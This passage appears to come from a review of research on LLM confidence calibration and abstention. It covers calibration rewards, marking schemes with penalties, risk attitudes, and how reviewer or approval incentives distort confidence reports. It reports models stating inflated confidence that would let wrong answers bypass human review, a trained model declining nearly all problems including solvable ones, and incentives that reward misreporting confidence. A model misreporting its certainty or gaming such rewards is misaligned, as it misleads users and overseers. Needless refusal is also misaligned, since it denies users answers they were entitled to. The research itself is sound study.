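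Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, made a broader comparison. They trained several models on BigMath, then tested them on six sets of mathematics questions and six others covering factual knowledge, science and reasoning. Their method, RL-ARC, has the model state its confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer. These are the results for Qwen3-8B.

| Training | Right in mathematics | Calibration error | Right in other subjects | Calibration error |
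|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the base model | 55.6% | 42 points | 51.4% | 34 points |
| Correctness only | 66.6% | 32 points | 47.2% | 48 points |
| Correctness plus Brier | 66.0% | 16 points | 51.0% | 22 points |
| RL-ARC | 66.1% | 15 points | 51.6% | 17 points |

As in the experiments by Damani and colleagues, training for correctness alone made calibration worse outside the training subject, and the Brier reward more than halved the resulting calibration error. The remaining error, 22 points on average, is too large for anyone who needs to rely on a stated confidence of 90%.

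RL-ARC's advantage may come partly from encouraging caution. When an answer is right, it deducts reward for any gap between the two confidence figures. When the answer is wrong, it deducts more the higher the confidence in the reasoning was. This keeps confidence in the reasoning low, which pulls the other figure down too. If both deductions had a weight of 1, a model with a 70% chance of being right would get the most reward by claiming about 58%. The reward is therefore not proper, but lowering stated confidence can improve calibration in an otherwise overconfident model.

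The loss of accuracy also varies between models. A version of Llama with 8 billion parameters was 52.1% accurate in mathematics after training with the Brier reward, compared with 56.7% with RL-ARC and 59.5% after training for correctness only. A model that has to learn both honest confidence and right answers may learn less of one, even though in theory the two don't compete under the Brier reward.

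Stating a threshold in the question doesn't solve the problem of unfamiliar subjects either. He and colleagues trained models on mathematics and HotpotQA. At a threshold of 90%, 81% of their smaller model's answers were right on average across the eight benchmarks. On a revised version of SimpleQA, its accuracy on the questions it answered was an average of 38 percentage points below the threshold. When a model overestimates its chance of being right, even a perfectly designed scoring rule leads it to answer questions it should have declined.

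## Checking whether models respond to confidence marks as students do

Training with a confidence reward changes a model whether or not anyone explains the marks to it. Students, however, read the marking scheme before they answer, and most UCL students who had practised chose sensible confidence levels. Researchers can test a trained model the same way by including the marking scheme in the question and comparing the confidence levels the model chooses with those that would earn the most marks.

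*Have LLMs Advanced Enough?* (Arora, Singh and Mausam, 2023) was an early test of GPT-4 on questions from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology, which deducts marks for wrong answers. GPT-4 did worse when the prompt explained the marking. It did better when the researchers decided whether to accept each answer. They collected several responses to each question, used the share that agreed on an answer as a measure of confidence, and accepted the answer only if that share was high enough. With this method, GPT-4's score would have put it in the top 10–20% of candidates in 2023.

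### The UCL marks on 31 models

*Check The Scoreboard* tested the UCL scheme on 31 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The prompt listed the gain and loss at each confidence level and included an instruction to choose a level according to certainty, but it didn't mention the 67% and 80% thresholds. Each model answered 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks: ARC (school science), MMLU (college subjects) and SuperGPQA (graduate subjects).

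On ARC and MMLU, most models chose level 3 for most questions. On SuperGPQA, many shifted towards levels 1 and 2, so their choices partly reflected the difficulty of the questions. OpenAI's GPT models shifted least, and the six models that chose level 1 least often on SuperGPQA were all GPT models.

The marks hardly changed which models ranked highest. The table shows how closely the ranking on ARC matched the number-right ranking after various changes to the test, where 1 means an identical order.

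| Change to the test | Agreement with the original ranking |
|---|---|
| Numbers instead of letters for the options | 0.98 |
| Options shuffled | 0.96 |
| UCL marks | 0.95 |
| Negative marking | 0.94 |
| Instructions reworded | 0.93 |
| A probability for every option, with the Brier score | 0.86 |

Rewording the instructions changed the models' ranking slightly more than the UCL marks did. One reason the marks had so little effect is that ARC is too easy. On the ordinary test, 25 of the 31 models got at least 94% right, and a model that accurate should choose level 3 nearly every time. The published CBM scores also seem to be average marks plus 6, divided by 9, the same conversion as in the prize lottery. On that scale, a model that always chooses level 3 scores exactly the proportion of answers it gets right. For 28 of the models, the CBM score on ARC was within 0.01 of the ordinary score.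 The ranking therefore can't distinguish a model that judges its certainty well from one that always claims level 3.

SuperGPQA is a better test, and the models did poorly on it. If the scores are scaled as they appear to be, GPT-5 averaged 1.12 marks a question. It got 76.5% right on the ordinary test, and at that accuracy it would average 0.77 marks by always choosing level 1, 1.06 at level 2 and 0.89 at level 3, so its choices of level helped a little. Each of the other 30 models would have earned more by always choosing level 1, and 28 of them averaged less than zero. GPT-5.2, which got 39% right on the ordinary test, lost about 1.7 marks a question.

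Some of these losses may come from badly formatted responses. When asked for a probability for every option, Llama 3.1 70B scored zero on ARC, which is hard to explain by a lack of knowledge, since ARC tests school science. But the general pattern is clear enough. A student with these results would learn after the first practice test that choosing level 3 was losing them marks.

### Raising the penalty

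If a model responds to the marks at all, a large enough penalty should make it stop answering questions it is unsure of. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* They gave 1 mark for a right answer and 0 for declining to answer, and deducted between 0.1 and 100 marks for a wrong answer. To maximise its expected score, a model should answer only when it is more than 9% sure at the smallest penalty and more than 99% sure at the largest.

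The penalty barely changed how often the models answered. Even on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, they kept answering nearly everything. Their stated confidence didn't change with the penalty either. The researchers then told the models to use their confidence to decide whether to answer, but this had hardly any effect.

To measure how much the models lost by this, they applied the best rule to each model's own stated confidence and removed the answers that the model should have withheld. The table gives results for five of the ten models on Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over penalties of 10 or more and adjusted for the size of the penalty. A model that declined every question would score 0.

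| Model | Average stated confidence | Score with its own decisions | Score with the best rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | −0.69 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning version | 76% | −0.61 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | −0.78 | −0.46 |

The rule cut the losses of all ten models, so their stated confidence contained useful information that their decisions didn't reflect. But none scored above zero, because their stated confidence was too high. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a calibration error of 73 points. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a stated figure may not match the model's internal estimate of its chances. That could explain why the decisions didn't match the figures, but it wouldn't make the decisions any better.

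Models responded more strongly to the marking scheme in a test that stated the confidence threshold. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, compare a model that knows the penalty for errors with students who adjust their guessing to a known marking scheme. For a 75% threshold, for example, they told models to decline if their chance of being right was below 75%, and gave 0.75 marks for declining. This creates the same incentive as deducting 3 marks for a wrong answer and giving none for a blank. They tested GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 4,326 SimpleQA questions at several thresholds, and the models declined more often as the threshold rose.

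With a penalty of 1, stating the rule raised every model's score. GPT-5 went from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4 from 0.02 to 0.22, and the other two gained less. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so they would have scored higher by declining every question.

It isn't clear why these models responded and the earlier ones barely did. Stating a threshold saves the model a calculation, but that may not explain the difference, because Kalai and colleagues got similar results in a small trial that stated penalties instead. The two tests also used different questions and mostly different models.

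### A response to the wording

Even a model that declines more often may not be following the marks. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, gave the same kind of instruction to 12 versions of four small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 75%, they declined 20% of the questions on average. When Moon added a line telling them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain", the average rose to 91%.

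That jump alone doesn't show that the models had become careful, because they still responded to the threshold in the wrong direction. Raising it from 50% to 90% should have increased the share of questions they declined, but the share fell by 0.8 percentage points with the new line in place and by 5.5 points without it. Other changes of wording had a far larger effect than the threshold. At 75%, one paraphrase of the rule led the models to decline 35% of questions, and another paraphrase of the same rule led them to decline 10%.

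Moon also looked for contradictions. A candidate who declines a question when the threshold is 50% shouldn't answer it when the threshold is 90%, unless they have changed their mind about the answer. Without the added line, the models made such reversals on 13.5% of questions on average, and one version did so on 40%.

These failures could come from poor estimates of the chance of being right or from a failure to apply the rule. For students, a few questions with known odds would show which, and Moon tried something similar with models. The prompt showed a model one of its own answers, stated that the answer had, for example, a 70% chance of being correct, gave the threshold and asked whether to submit the answer or abstain. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the small models averaged 0.04. They averaged 0.18 when the prompt gave only the numbers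 and no question. The test is imperfect because some models also relied on their own view of the answer even when the prompt gave the odds.

Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31 when they were given the odds. But raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased the share of ordinary questions they declined by only about 3 percentage points. They resemble a student who chooses the right confidence level when guessing the colour of a ball drawn from a bag, but ignores the marking scheme in a physiology exam.

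Models can also be too cautious. Moon cites an experiment by Kumaran and colleagues in which GPT-4o declined to answer 47% of questions at a threshold of only 10%. As in exams, testing at a single threshold can't show whether a candidate is following the rule, so the test has to vary the marks and check that the decisions change with them. Newer models may follow stated marks better, because the models Moon tested are much weaker than the best current ones, and the stronger models in the other tests have since had successors. In three of the model families Moon tested, the larger model responded more to the threshold when it had the odds.

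### Attitudes to risk

Students who play safe probably do so because they dislike losses. Some models don't show this dislike when choosing between gambles. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports tests with even chances of a gain or a loss, much like the coin tosses in the German exam study. Qwen3 models that reason before answering gave losses about the same weight as gains. Unlike the loss-averse students in the German study, they would have no reason to depart from the UCL thresholds.

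Several models without a reasoning stage gave results that made little sense. Some seemed more willing to gamble when the possible loss was larger. The researchers took this as a sign that the models had not understood the task, which seems more likely than a real preference for larger losses.

*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) found a similar divide among 20 models. Reasoning models came close to choosing the highest average payoff, whether the prompt described the results as gains or losses. Conversational models were less rational, and both this wording and the order of the options affected their choices. Training in mathematical reasoning appeared to be a major cause of the difference, based on comparisons of related open models.

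A model that declines too seldom might still have a high tolerance for risk. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) describes a way to separate a model's estimate of a risk from its willingness to take it. A teacher has to make the same distinction with a cautious student.

Boldness is an unlikely explanation for the results of the penalty experiment. Suppose a model is 67% sure, the average confidence GPT-5-mini stated. With a penalty of 100, answering is worthwhile only if 0.67 is greater than 0.33 × 100 × w, where w is the weight on losses. So w must be below about 0.02, meaning a lost mark matters at most about a fiftieth as much as a gained one. With a penalty of 10, w could be as high as 0.2. A model with any fixed weight between these two would answer at the smaller penalty and decline at the larger one. Since the models answered about as often at both,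 the penalty probably played no part in whether they answered.

### How exams differ from training

Confidence marks could still work as a training reward, because training doesn't depend on the model understanding the marks. The Pittsburgh problem with showing people the exact rewards also has no obvious counterpart in training if the model never sees the figures.

Students are more flexible, though, because they can read a new set of marks before each exam and change their strategy at once. He et al. point out that training with one fixed penalty gives a model only one trade-off between answering and declining. To make the model more careful, a developer would have to train it again or include the threshold in the questions from the start.

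Training can also fail to teach a model a strategy that a student would see immediately. According to *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026), the penalty rule is provably right for a rational agent, but a model trained on it can drift towards answering nothing. In one run described in *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), a high penalty led a model to decline at least 99% of problems, including every one it had solved eight times out of eight before training, which a student with the same record would have good reason to answer.

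Attitudes to risk are less of a problem in training models than in examining students. A student's caution comes from what the marks mean to them, whereas standard training maximises average reward, with no pass mark and no extra weight on losses. Unless normalisation distorts the rewards, a designer therefore has no reason to soften the penalties to allow for risk aversion.

A model in training gets a separate reward for each response, but not the summary by certainty level that UCL students saw. Its developer can calculate the percentage correct at each level, with much less error from chance. For 10,000 answers at 80% accuracy, the standard error is 0.4 percentage points.

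Such checks are still needed because an incentive doesn't ensure that a model can accurately estimate its chance of success, as *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes about its own scoring rule. Moore (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that 11 models were overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest ones. People make the same mistakes, but UCL students were more often too cautious in exams. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, compared 15 leading models by their Brier scores. Several did worse than a calibrated random guesser would have, and the most accurate model wasn't the best calibrated, so developers can't assume that a more accurate model will also be better calibrated.

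The last difference is that an exam marks every answer, including those the student was unsure of. Training can mark only the questions a program can check, and most everyday requests to a model are never marked. Stated confidence can also be worthless on tasks without a clear right answer. *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash mark 761 student assignments and state their confidence in each mark, but left the confidence figures out of its analysis because they were uninformative.

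### When a report has a second consequence

Outside an exam, someone may use a model's confidence reports to decide which answers to send to a human reviewer. This works only if the model reports doubt when it should. *The Metacognitive Probe* (Oliveira, 2026) put 12 factual questions to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The model stated 100% confidence on 11 answers and 95% on the other, although the scoring program counted only eight as right. A system that sent answers with less than 80% confidence to a reviewer would have sent none of the 12.

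This was a small exploratory study, and one of the four "errors" was a correct list of names with an extra middle initial. On a different set of 24 questions, the same model's confidence followed its accuracy reasonably well. A developer who tested only that set would not have seen that the review rule could fail.

The review can also change the incentive to report honestly. Suppose a designer uses the UCL marks and sends every level 1 answer to a reviewer, whose help is worth an extra half mark to whoever gave the answer. A student might value a tutor's explanation, for example. A model would have a similar incentive if the developer gave it extra reward in training for results that a reviewer had improved.

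If p is the chance of being right, level 1 is now worth p + 0.5 marks on average, while level 2 is still worth 4p − 2 and level 3 is still worth 9p − 6. At 80%, levels 2 and 3 both average 1.2 marks and level 1 averages 1.3. Below 80%, level 1 is even further ahead of level 2, and above 80%, level 3 beats level 2, so level 2 is never the best choice. Levels 1 and 3 have the same average when p + 0.5 = 9p − 6, which gives p = 81.25%, and level 3 is the best choice only above that.

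The effect grows with the size of the benefit.

| Extra benefit from reporting level 1 | Level 2 pays best | Level 3 pays best |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67–80% | above 80% |
| 0.25 marks | 75–80% | above 80% |
| 0.5 marks | never | above 81% |
| 1 mark | never | above 88% |
| 2 marks | never | never |

Level 2 disappears once the benefit reaches 0.4 marks. At 2 marks, even a candidate who is completely certain gains nothing by saying so.

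If choosing level 1 brings a benefit worth half a mark, the threshold for level 3 hardly moves, so a designer who checked only the most confident answers would see little wrong. The reviewer who checks the level 1 answers would notice sooner. If certainty is spread evenly from 50% to 100%, an honest candidate puts a third of the answers at level 1 without the benefit and 62.5% with it. The reviewer then has almost twice as many answers to check and can't tell those that are 80% certain from pure guesses.

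If the reviewer's help is worth half a mark only when the answer was wrong, level 1 averages p + 0.5(1 − p) marks. Level 2 is then still the best choice between 71% and 80%, a narrower range than without the help. A benefit can also raise the confidence a model reports. If users prefer confident answers and their approval adds half a mark to every level 3 report, level 3 becomes the best choice at 70% instead of 80%.

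A designer who knows the size of the benefit can cancel it. Taking half a mark off both results at level 1, so that a right answer earns 0.5 and a wrong one loses 0.5, restores the thresholds of 67% and 80%. A designer who doesn't know the size could choose answers for review at random, so that a low report no longer brings extra help, but the reviewer would then spend less time on the answers most likely to be wrong.
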